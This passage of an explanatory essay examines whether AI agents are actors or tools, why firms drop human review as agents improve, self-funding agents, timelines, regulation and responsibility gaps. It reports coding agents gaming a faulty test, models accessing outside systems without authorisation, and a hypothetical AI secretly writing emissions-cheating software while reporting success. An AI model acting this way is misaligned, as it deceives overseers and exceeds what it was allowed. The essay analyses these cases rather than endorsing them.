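Mounk asked what would stop agents from taking over the other two parts as they improve. For now, one obstacle is reliability. Narayanan compares two agents with 70% accuracy. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, and the other has a 30% chance of failing on any task. If each attempts every task three times, the first gets 70% of tasks right on all three attempts, and the second only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A business can safely automate the tasks the first agent always gets right, but it can't safely automate any with the second.

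Narayanan's team measured consistency and three other aspects of reliability: handling small changes in the environment, detecting whether a task succeeded, and failing in ways that people can fix. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people.

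This explains why people stay in charge now, but not why they would stay in charge once agents are reliable, as Narayanan hopes they will be. He limits the prediction, saying the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems start building better successors.

The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection has merit, because slow adoption gives people time to respond but does not guarantee that a response will work.

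Much therefore depends on the prescription. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would be "already dystopian" even if the AI were aligned with human values, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He says that preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work, and that success is not guaranteed.

This is an important concession to the actor view. A crane remains a tool without any policy to keep it one. If AI remains a tool only as long as people choose to keep it one, then "tool" describes an arrangement between people and the technology, and that arrangement can change. Andon Labs has already changed part of it in one shop by letting an agent hire the staff.

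### The argument from corporations

Harari's claim needs a supporting argument, because "by itself" is ambiguous. AI agents do make decisions by themselves in the sense that nobody dictates each step, but people usually set them going. The philosopher Christian List offers a more careful case for the actor view. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, begins with firms, courts and states:

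1. Social scientists cannot make sense of what some organised groups do without treating the group itself as an agent with goals.
2. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires crediting it with some property, there is a provisional reason to believe that it has the property.
3. So there is a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are agents.

A group of people can be treated as a single agent when doing so makes its behavior easier to explain. Economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit, and political scientists often model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not count as one agent, because treating them that way does not help explain anything they do.

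List defines an agent as something that has some states representing how things are and others representing how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. Brains, organisations and computers can all meet these conditions. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

The first premise is true of only some AI systems. It is false of the lunch shop's two-line price table, since anyone can read the table and know what the price will be. It is more plausible for the language models that set prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments. Nobody can read a model's next price from its billions of parameters, but we can predict it fairly well by assuming that the model is trying to avoid a price war. When the researchers added that concern to one agent's notes, the agent charged more, so the explanation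 refers to something that affects behaviour.

The second premise has exceptions, because some useful assumptions are false. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though no such sphere exists. This is why List calls the reason provisional. For him, successfully interpreting something as an agent is only evidence that it meets the three conditions. Researchers can look for more direct evidence by changing the internal state that supposedly represents the world and watching how the system behaves, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello model.

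The parallel is weaker than the argument about groups. People make up a corporation, but they only build and start an AI system. List acknowledges this difference and argues that it makes AI systems more independent, since a firm cannot act unless some of its members do. He compares the designers of an AI system to parents, who helped shape their adult child but do not perform the child's actions.

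But the same difference also supports the instrument view, because corporate plans have so far depended on people who can think ahead and reflect on themselves. Margaryan could therefore accept that a firm is an agent because its staff supply those abilities, and still deny that an AI system is one. Corporations show that an agent need not be an individual human being, but not that it can do without human minds, so the case for AI agency has to rest on what AI systems themselves do.

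Corporations are evidence that something can be both an actor and an instrument. Shareholders own a firm to make money, which makes it their instrument, but its competitors still have to deal with it as an actor.

### The Volkswagen emissions fraud

In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) divide the credit for an action between people and their tools by distinguishing two kinds of agency. Anything that affects what happens has causal agency, while intentional agency belongs to beings whose intentions start the chain of causes. An alarm clock and a friend can both alert someone that it is time to leave, but only the friend deserves praise for remembering.

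Johnson and Verdicchio argue that neither kind of agency is enough to explain the result when people act through technology. They propose "triadic agency", in which a user wants to achieve something and delegates the task, a designer creates an artefact to do it, and the artefact supplies the causal power. The "user" is whoever commissions the artefact, and may never operate it.

Their example is the fraud that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uncovered at Volkswagen in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars used sensors to detect emissions tests. During a test, it adjusted the valves and catalytic converters to keep emissions low. In normal driving, it turned this equipment off, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

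Volkswagen's top managers were the users, its engineers were the designers, and the cheating software was the artefact. The managers wanted a car that met both the emissions standards and their own performance targets. According to the managers, the engineers realised that the engines could not meet the standards without major investment, did not want to tell their superiors, and added the software on their own initiative.

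The managers, the engineers and the software were all essential to the fraud. The software even helped shape the engineers' intentions, since they could plan this kind of cheating only because software could recognise a test. But nobody suggested blaming the software. People argued about what the managers and engineers had intended, including whether the managers had created a culture where engineers were afraid to report failure.

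### When the system chooses the means

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the EPA's test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports success, and regulators later discover that it has written much the same cheating software. This scenario was futuristic in 2018, but Vaid's coding agents have since done something similar on a small scale.

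On the triadic account, the AI now takes the designer's place but has only causal agency, like the software it wrote. The managers are the only contributors with intentions, so the inquiry turns first to them and then to an earlier triad, in which the managers commissioned the AI and human engineers built it. The questions there are whether the managers asked for a system that would solve problems regardless of legality, and whether the engineers checked that it would have to obey regulations.

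The account still helps identify the people involved, but it describes what happened less well because it puts the AI designer and the cheating software in the same category. Suppose the EPA started testing cars on ordinary roads. The cheating software would keep checking for a laboratory test, and the car would fail. An AI designer that still had the goal of passing could look for another method, perhaps an honest one. The two systems differ in whether they respond to consequences, which is the second condition for being a causal participant. The triad should therefore distinguish artefacts that carry out a chosen method from artefacts that choose the method.

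Replacing the engineers with an AI also changes what the people involved intended. According to the managers, the engineers knew they were deceiving a regulator. With an AI in their place, there might be no person who intended a deception or knew of one. The managers would still have intended to pass a test cheaply, but that is not the same as intending fraud. Johnson and Verdicchio allow for this by noting that the managers might be guilty only of negligence.

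The chain may also be longer than in the imagined case where Volkswagen has an AI built for designing cars. A carmaker today could rent a general-purpose model from one company and the software around it from another, and neither supplier might have thought about emissions tests. Each further link adds people whose intentions had less to do with the outcome.

Johnson and Verdicchio deny that the AI has intentions because they hold that computation and human intention are different kinds of thing. They admit that they have no decisive evidence against the opposite view. The triad can do without this premise, since whether a system chooses its methods can be tested without deciding whether it has a mind. Nor does their reason for holding only people responsible depend on it. They regard responsibility as a means of motivating people to behave well, so it should fall on those who can prevent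 harm. (Whether someone is always fairly to blame is a separate question.)

### Disagreements about the word

Some of these positions conflict less than they seem to, because they set different requirements for agency.

| View | What agency requires | Do AI systems have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Margaryan | Forethought, intention, self-regulation and self-reflection | Not at present |
| Cossette-Lefebvre | Pursuing one's own ends | No, people assign the goals |
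| Popa | Acting by oneself according to a goal or norm | Yes, but the main goals are human |
| List | Representing the world, having goals and acting on both | Yes, if they are sophisticated enough |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | Making a difference (causal) or acting on an intention (intentional) | Causal agency only |

A single system could fit every row except perhaps the last, where Johnson and Verdicchio's denial of intention may contradict List. It might represent the world and act on goals that people gave it, without reflecting on itself. Sebo proposes to avoid the disagreement by distinguishing minimal agency, which is adaptive, goal-directed behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds the ability to examine and revise them. One can then ask which capacity matters for a given question.

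The remaining disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test whether an AI system finds a new method when the old one fails, and they can use records of use to count how many decisions people still make. Harari and Narayanan differ most over the future. Harari thinks AI could take power from people, while Narayanan thinks people can keep it. They should therefore make different predictions about, for instance, how many companies will let software hire people without review.

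### Does calling it an agent change anything?

People also disagree about the effects of calling AI systems agents. In their 2025 conference paper *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame for harm could then fall on an opaque neural network instead of the company that built it.

They trace part of the confusion to how computer scientists have defined "agent". They compared six definitions from AI research in the 1990s. All six included the ability to control behaviour and to design it to accomplish something. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipating how others would react, and it was also the only one with any element of accountability, namely obligations to others. A sociologist who reads that a program is an agent may therefore take this to mean that it can answer for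 its conduct, which most of those definitions left out.

Timaite and Castelle go further and argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, not a property of a system. On this view, it makes no sense to say that a model has more agency than its predecessor. They want researchers to study when and why people start treating an AI system as an agent. In one experiment they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not.

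Studying whether people regard an AI system as an agent is useful, but it is no substitute for studying what the system does. In Fish and colleagues' market, each AI seller responded to its rival's prices without being told that the rival was a program. How the sellers adapted did not depend on whether anyone regarded them as agents. Researchers can test the two separately by changing the system's circumstances while people's beliefs stay the same, and by changing what people believe about an identical system.

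The second kind of test could also check the claim about blame. Researchers could give people the same report of a costly mistake, calling the software an "agent" in half the copies and a "tool" in the other half, and ask how much the company that made it should pay. If Timaite and Castelle's concern is right, people who read "agent" should name a smaller sum. The result could also be the opposite, because "tool" can shift blame to the user. People seldom blame a hammer's manufacturer for what someone hits with it. A company might therefore prefer to advertise its software as an agent but, after an accident, describe it as a tool that the customer misused.

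"Normal" is also a loaded word. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) draws attention to the rhetoric of calling AI normal, and Narayanan says people often wrongly assume they know what he means by the word.

Changing the vocabulary would not remove every effect of software that behaves like a person. At the May symposium, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel described what he calls "agentic distrust", which arises when people can no longer tell whether they are dealing with a human. Ordinary social life relies on treating others as people who can explain themselves and apologise. Someone who suspects a message came from a machine may stop treating the sender this way, and if the suspicion is wrong, they will be treating a real person as an object to manage or ignore.

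## Could AI agents come to act without people directing them?

AI agents already act without people checking their decisions, and this will probably become more common even if nobody sets out to make machines more independent. Checking an agent's work costs money and becomes less worthwhile as the agent makes fewer mistakes. Agents that pursue goals no one gave them are rarer, and there is little sign yet of agents that support themselves with money only they control.

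### Three kinds of independence

An agent acts unreviewed if its decisions take effect before a person has looked at them, which depends more on permission than on skill. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) distinguishes autonomy as a capability, meaning the knowledge and experience to decide well, from autonomy as a right, meaning the authority to commit resources and carry out decisions. Luna, the shop manager, had the authority to keep reordering stock that wasn't selling, while a much more capable agent may need approval to send an email.

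An agent acts on a goal no one set if its conduct can't be explained by the goals its user or developer chose. This requires training to leave the agent with a tendency strong enough to compete with its instructions. Vaid's coding agents showed such a tendency on a small scale when they tailored code to a faulty test despite instructions not to. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models got into outside systems without authorisation during testing. Those models may only have been pursuing an approved goal by unapproved means, which is a different failure from acting on a goal no one set.

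Yang and Zhai expect a more gradual route, in which people specify only broad objectives, such as social welfare, and agents work out the smaller objectives, decide how to measure success and look for resources. There need not be a single moment when people lose control. But "make a profit" leaves the agent much more to decide than "order 40 tins of seafood", and as instructions get broader, it becomes harder to say whose goal the agent is pursuing.

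An agent acts with resources of its own if it controls money or computing power that its operator can't simply take back. To keep doing so, it must earn enough to cover its running costs. Luna spent thousands of dollars, but on a company card that Andon Labs could have cancelled.

An agent can have any one of these three kinds of independence without the others. A trading program with its own funds might keep pursuing its founder's aims after the founder dies, much as a charitable trust keeps funding a dead donor's cause. Nobody would review its actions and it would fund itself, but its goal would still come from a person. An agent with all three kinds would be much harder to stop, because nobody would approve its actions, set its goals or fund it.

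### Why better agents get less review

A firm that checks each of its agent's actions gains whenever a reviewer catches a costly error. On average, review pays if

error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of the review

Suppose an error costs $1,000, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and each review costs $10. At a 2% error rate, review saves an average of 0.02 × $1,000 × 0.8 = $16 per action, so it is worth the $10. If the error rate falls to 1%, the saving drops to $8 and review costs more than it saves.

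| Cost per action | 2% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that slip past review | $4 | $2 |
| Review itself | $10 | $10 |
| Total with review | $14 | $12 |
| Total without review | $20 | $10 |

A firm that minimises its costs will therefore review the worse agent but not the better one. When the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the firm stops reviewing, so the uncorrected loss per action rises from $4 to $10, even though the firm's total cost per action falls from $14 to $10. Review costs more than it saves once the error rate is below 1.25%. Without review, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4% before uncorrected errors did as little damage as they did with review at 2%.

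If the firm bears the whole loss, dropping review is reasonable because review costs more than the losses it prevents. At a 1% error rate, a rival that kept reviewing would pay $12 for what costs everyone else $10.

The result is worse when outsiders bear part of the loss. If half of it falls on customers or neighbours and the agent still errs 2% of the time, review prevents only $8 of the firm's losses per action. The firm therefore drops review, which cuts its own cost from $12 to $10 but raises the outsiders' loss from $2 to $10. The total cost rises from $14 to $20. The firm would resume review only if the error rate rose above 2.5%.

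Careless review also weakens the case for reviewing at all. Reviewers who approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do with single actions, may catch far fewer than 80% of errors. If they caught 20%, review would be worth its cost only at error rates above 5%. The firm could train its reviewers, or it could conclude that they are a waste of money.

Firms have good reason to keep people involved in big decisions after they have stopped checking small ones. When an error costs $100,000, checking an agent that errs 1% of the time is worth up to $800. Andon Labs' staff, for example, reviewed a dismissal but not orders for tinned fish. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that an agent might pay $0.001 for one answer from a model, and that having a person oversee that payment would cost far more than the payment itself. Checking each payment of that size would not be worthwhile at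 any error rate. A person can still check totals, since spending $10 to look over a day's million payments costs a thousandth of a cent for each. Checking totals limits how much the agent spends, but reveals little about whether it bought the right things.

All of this assumes that people do the reviewing. An automated check that cost 10 cents and caught half the errors would pay for itself at any error rate above 0.02%, so there may be more review even as people do less of it. This is a reason for optimism about mistakes. However, a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and so be least likely to catch the errors that the agent is most prone to make. The decisions would also still take effect without a person having looked at them.

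### Agents that had to earn their keep

People tell most agents what to do and pay for their computing. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) tested what agents would do if they had to obtain resources to keep running and had no instructions about how to treat one another. The experiments put six initially identical agents in a simulated world for up to 25 days. Each started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its underlying model. An agent that ran out of energy stopped permanently. New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker had to accept each solution.

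The agents could send messages, give energy away, vote and stand for office. Zhang and Shang ran 24 such worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. In the 12 worlds of their main comparison, agents made 86 transfers of energy, including 18 short loans. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that would otherwise have had too little energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of those agents were still running after it.

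Agents also traded votes for access to puzzles, but only where the winner of an election decided who got them. That was the rule in half of the 12 worlds. In the other half, agents held the same elections but the system handed out the puzzles at random. Not all agents kept their promises, and one candidate who had promised a supporter a puzzle won, gave all three to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

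Control over the work also made the agents less equal. Worlds with a real allocator scored 0.085 higher on a 0-to-1 scale that combines inequality in access to puzzles with inequality in energy. But they had fewer days on which nobody got any work, so the agents were not clearly worse off with an allocator.

In four worlds, Zhang and Shang then made energy a number that agents could still see and transfer but no longer needed. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matched worlds. In another four, they deleted the instruction to survive but still stopped any agent that ran out of energy, and transfers hardly changed. The agents were responding to the consequences of running out rather than to the wording of a prompt, which meets the second condition for a causal participant.

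The detailed results are uncertain because there were so few worlds. Nearly all of the fall in transfers came from two GPT worlds, since the matched DeepSeek worlds had almost no transfers to begin with. Zhang and Shang also report a rise in promises of access to work from the same change, but it came entirely from DeepSeek worlds. The averages therefore combine two model families that behaved quite differently.

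It is also unclear how much of this economy the agents created. The experimenters supplied the means to transfer energy and hold elections, and the models had learned from vast amounts of human writing about loans, favours and campaign promises. Zhang and Shang showed that supplying the means was not enough, though they tested this in only one extra world, which had no puzzles. Agents there sent 83 messages and transferred nothing. Still, their agents used institutions that people had built for them and did not invent an economy themselves.

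The agents also did not earn enough to cover their running costs. Across the 12 main worlds, they earned 944 units, while their running costs came to about 3,800 at the published prices. They covered the rest from the energy they started with. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days, roughly as long as it would have lasted by doing nothing. The puzzles offered more than enough energy for all six agents, so they fell short because they could not solve the puzzles reliably. Their market was also unusually easy, with a customer that posted its prices and bought every correct solution. Luna, by contrast, had to find its own customers, and its shop lost money.

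### What a wallet lets an agent do

An AI agent can't open an ordinary bank account, because banks ask for identity documents and software has none, but it can hold cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a shared record of payments kept by many computers, and anyone can use one by generating a pair of linked numbers called keys. The public key identifies the account, and the private key is used to sign payments out of it. The computers check the signature, but not whether a person or a program made it.

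According to Xu, this lets agents pay each other tiny amounts, which card networks can't handle economically when they charge a minimum fee of around $0.30. Agents can also use smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that hold money and release it when a condition is met. One agent could deposit payment for a calculation, another could submit proof of having done it, and the contract would check the proof and pay. Neither agent would have to trust the other or be able to sue. This works because a program can check a calculation. Paying for a wedding cake this way would require somebody to report what the cake was like, and the payment would then depend on that person.

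Having a wallet doesn't make an agent a legal owner. Xu accepts that agents have no legal identity, and that putting one inside a shell company still leaves it dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. The agent also doesn't fully control the wallet, because anyone who copies the private key can empty the account, and whoever operates the agent's computer can usually copy it. Special hardware can keep the key secret even from the operator, as Xu notes, but the operator could still switch the machine off.

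Xu proposes to close this gap by having agents rent computing power and buy electricity with what they earn, so that they can keep going without human money. Xu presents this as a design and does not report any agents doing it. Xu also holds that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper and that people must specify their goals.

In place of courts, Xu proposes that agents build up a public record of their work and stake it as security, so that cheating would lose them future business. But an agent with a ruined reputation can generate new keys and start again under a new identity almost for free, so the threat deters only agents whose reputation is worth more than they could gain by cheating.

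Xu goes further and argues that agents remain tools as long as they depend on human intermediaries. That is too strict a standard for participation. An employee can move a market by spending the company's money, and the agents in Project Deal changed what people paid though they held nothing themselves. A wallet can, however, make it harder for the person who set up the agent to take the money back.

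Yang and Zhai doubt that agents built to survive on their own resources will ever predominate, because such agents would be risky and of little economic use. They seem right that most firms won't buy them. But there could still be many such agents, since software is easy to copy and a single eccentric or criminal could release one. A firm's profit-seeking agent might also come to hoard resources because they are useful for nearly any goal, even if nobody designed it to survive.

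### How soon?

Two prominent forecasts seem to be decades apart, partly because they concern different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow development.

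Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers every mainly non-physical occupation. In each one, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions.

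Those dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, experts' answers imply a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives before 2065. Without the assumption, the dates would be later, and the chance that the milestone has arrived would probably pass 50% in the late 2050s.

The two groups plainly disagree, and their different definitions can't explain the whole gap between their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That test requires more ability than the institute's, although it has no limit on cost and doesn't depend on a panel agreeing.

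They also had different evidence. The institute ran its survey in April and May, while Lifland and colleagues relied most on a later estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so their main evidence is uncertain. But the panel may have been too cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

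The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Less than three months later, the group found that even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up implied by METR's figures. Revising a forecast after such a surprise is sensible, but a forecast that one report can move so far could easily move again. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

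These forecasts concern autonomy as a capability, in Yang and Zhai's terms, not independence. An agent that could do all of a company's research might still have to submit every experiment for approval. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher refers to what a company would prefer, not to what the company would do. Still, a company that preferred AI researchers to the best people in the world would find human review slow and expensive, and the calculation about review suggests that it would cut back.

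### What could hold this back

Unreliability is the main restraint at present. If a model fails one in five three-hour tasks, its work is worth paying to review even when the stakes are modest. Unreliability would also bankrupt most agents that tried to support themselves, as it did in Zhang and Shang's worlds. But developers are working to make models more reliable, and review will stop being worth its cost well before errors disappear.

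Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, directly changes the firm's calculation. Yang and Zhai hold that people who let an agent decide implicitly accept accountability for its errors, as car owners do when they let software drive. In the earlier example, a firm that paid for only half the damage dropped review at a 2% error rate. It would keep reviewing if it had to pay for all the damage. At a 1% error rate, it would drop review even under full liability, and the people it harmed would be compensated for the harm but not protected from it. Liability is also less effective when a firm can't afford the damages, and it has almost no effect when an AI agent has no identifiable owner.

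Governments could also forbid some kinds of AI system. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution.

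The bill mostly restricts systems by what they can do rather than by how much freedom they have. It would ban a very capable model even if people approved its every action, but might allow a mediocre agent with a wallet and no supervisor. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research, so on their own account the bill would outlaw AI now in use.

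That is a serious drawback, but there is a case for regulating capability. Before a model's release, inspectors can test what it can do, whereas a customer can switch off human review at any time by changing a setting. The bill also treats the ability to subvert shutdown commands as dangerous, and that ability does affect whether people could regain control.

Before November's midterm elections, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might attract Republican votes. Such a law would address human direction of AI more directly. According to Reason, however, the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once,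 without defining it, and the definition would matter a great deal because AI already helps to build its successors.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. The first requires that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use.

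A firm could meet the British standard with agents that bought and sold all day without anyone approving each trade, as long as someone was watching and could stop them. An agent that controlled its money with a cryptographic key its operator could not read would be harder to reconcile with the standard.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he admits the world needs to move faster than that. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher may already exist by the time of the summit. The article also quotes the advice behind Burnham's call, in which Britain's AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability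 to oversee and control them.

The United States may not join an international compact on AI. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump dismissed international guardrails in September, writing that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so a compact without the United States would leave two of the leading developers free to decide how much their agents can do on their own.

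## Who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm?

The people who built, deployed or ran an AI agent are usually to blame for the risk they took with it, even if none of them could have predicted the particular act that caused harm. Some harms may be nobody's fault, but they are probably rarer than the philosophers who first raised the problem suggested. Even when someone is responsible, it may be impossible in practice to find them.

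Responsibility can be causal or moral. Causal responsibility is how far an outcome depended on what a person or system did. Moral responsibility is being a fitting target of blame or praise for that outcome. A storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck, but nobody blames the storm. AI agents are a harder case because they choose between courses of action, as people do, yet blaming them seems to make little more sense than blaming the storm.

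### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, some argue, no one can fairly be held morally responsible. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual, even an unwritten one, gives users control by letting them know what to expect.

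Matthias then imagines an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer installed a sound learning program, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and nobody at the company could have predicted what it would do that day. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try some things that turn out badly.

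Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers without malfunctioning. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would tie up too many military resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody to charge for the aircraft's decision. The programmers built the aircraft to make its own decisions, the officer who sent it did not control what it decided, and nobody can punish a machine.

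The combined argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and knew enough to foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system can neither control nor foresee some of what it does.
3. It is not fair to blame the system itself.
4. So a learning system can cause harm for which it is not fair to blame anyone.

Sparrow adds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he expects society to have to deal with the responsibility gap.

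Matthias's explanation of the loss of control does not quite fit today's agents, whose parameters usually stay fixed in use. These agents are hard to predict because they respond to whatever text they come across, and some can rewrite their own standing instructions.

### Could the machine answer for itself?

Most philosophers accept that blaming an AI system is a mistake. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) gives the majority's argument that AI systems lack freedom, higher-level intentions and the ability to act for reasons.

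In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer begin their account of responsibility with skill. A skilled driver who takes a bend badly can recognise what went wrong, treat it as a reason to drive differently and explain this to a passenger. If a future AI system could do the same, they would call it responsible for its performance in a basic sense. Moral responsibility would also require it to respond to moral reasons, and they leave open whether a machine could.

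Whether it would make sense to blame such a system also depends on the purpose of blame. If the purpose is to improve behaviour, a system that changes its behaviour when corrected might be a suitable target even if it feels nothing. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that people may want wrongdoers to suffer because suffering makes wrongdoers care about the harm they did, in which case a system that could learn to care in another way would not need to suffer. If the purpose is retribution or comfort for the victim, a machine without feelings is a poor target.

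It seems safe to assume that current AI agents cannot be held responsible for the harm they cause. Developers can retrain a model that has behaved badly, but this is no more a form of blame than retraining a spam filter. An agent can write an apology, but it cannot bear a penalty or repair the damage, as the Truthdig opinion article *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* points out.

### Blame for taking the risk

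The second premise is weaker, because although makers and users often cannot predict a particular act, they can often predict what kind of mistake a system will make and roughly how often. Suppose a company's agent handles a million refund requests a year and wrongly refuses one in a thousand. The company cannot know which customers will lose out, but it can expect about 1,000 wrongful refusals a year. If it gives those customers no way to appeal, it is to blame for losses it could foresee. Large-scale use makes such mistakes easier to predict, because the company soon has records of what goes wrong.

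Failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm is negligence. Matthias anticipated this reply and allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings. He called that a different point because it concerns the sale, not what the lift did. Kasirzadeh and McGeer similarly distinguish responsibility for delegating a choice from responsibility for the choice itself.

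How much this distinction matters depends on the harm. If a human clerk wrongly refused a refund, the customer would normally accuse the clerk of carelessness, so blaming the company for carelessness leaves little out. In the bombing, an officer who sent out a poorly tested aircraft was reckless. But the killing of the prisoners was deliberate and no person intended it, so no one can be blamed for anything as serious as what happened.

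Negligence also doesn't cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care and nobody expected that kind of harm. Such cases are not new. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and the delay in radio signals. He says nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from any advanced technology.

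AI agents could still make harm that is nobody's fault more common, because they make so many decisions. They could also make "nobody could have known" a more tempting excuse. That excuse is weak when a more predictable system would have worked, because choosing the less predictable one was itself careless.

### Taking responsibility in advance

Someone could also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, where a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever the robots do. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for autonomous weapons.

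*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's objection that if we insist the officer is responsible, we will sometimes hold officers entirely responsible for actions they had no control over. This is less unfair if the officer consented. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, and cannot complain that they had no control over the friend's spending. But people do not usually think the guarantor has behaved badly. Similarly, an officer's agreement to take responsibility can settle in advance who must explain and pay for what the machine does, but it does not make the officer guilty of it.

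The arrangement also creates scapegoats if the person has no power over the system. The Truthdig article, by a bioethicist, proposes a publicly named "human-of-record" for each agent. This person would set limits on what the agent may do, could stop it at any time, and would remain answerable even if it exceeded those limits.

A more common proposal is to have a person approve each decision, but Buddeberg sets demanding conditions for it. The reviewer must understand how the system reaches its proposals, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to do so. If nobody can understand why a system reached a conclusion, a reviewer cannot justify it to the people affected. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of the agent's permission requests, and their reviews may often be much less thorough than Buddeberg requires.

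### Do gaps matter?

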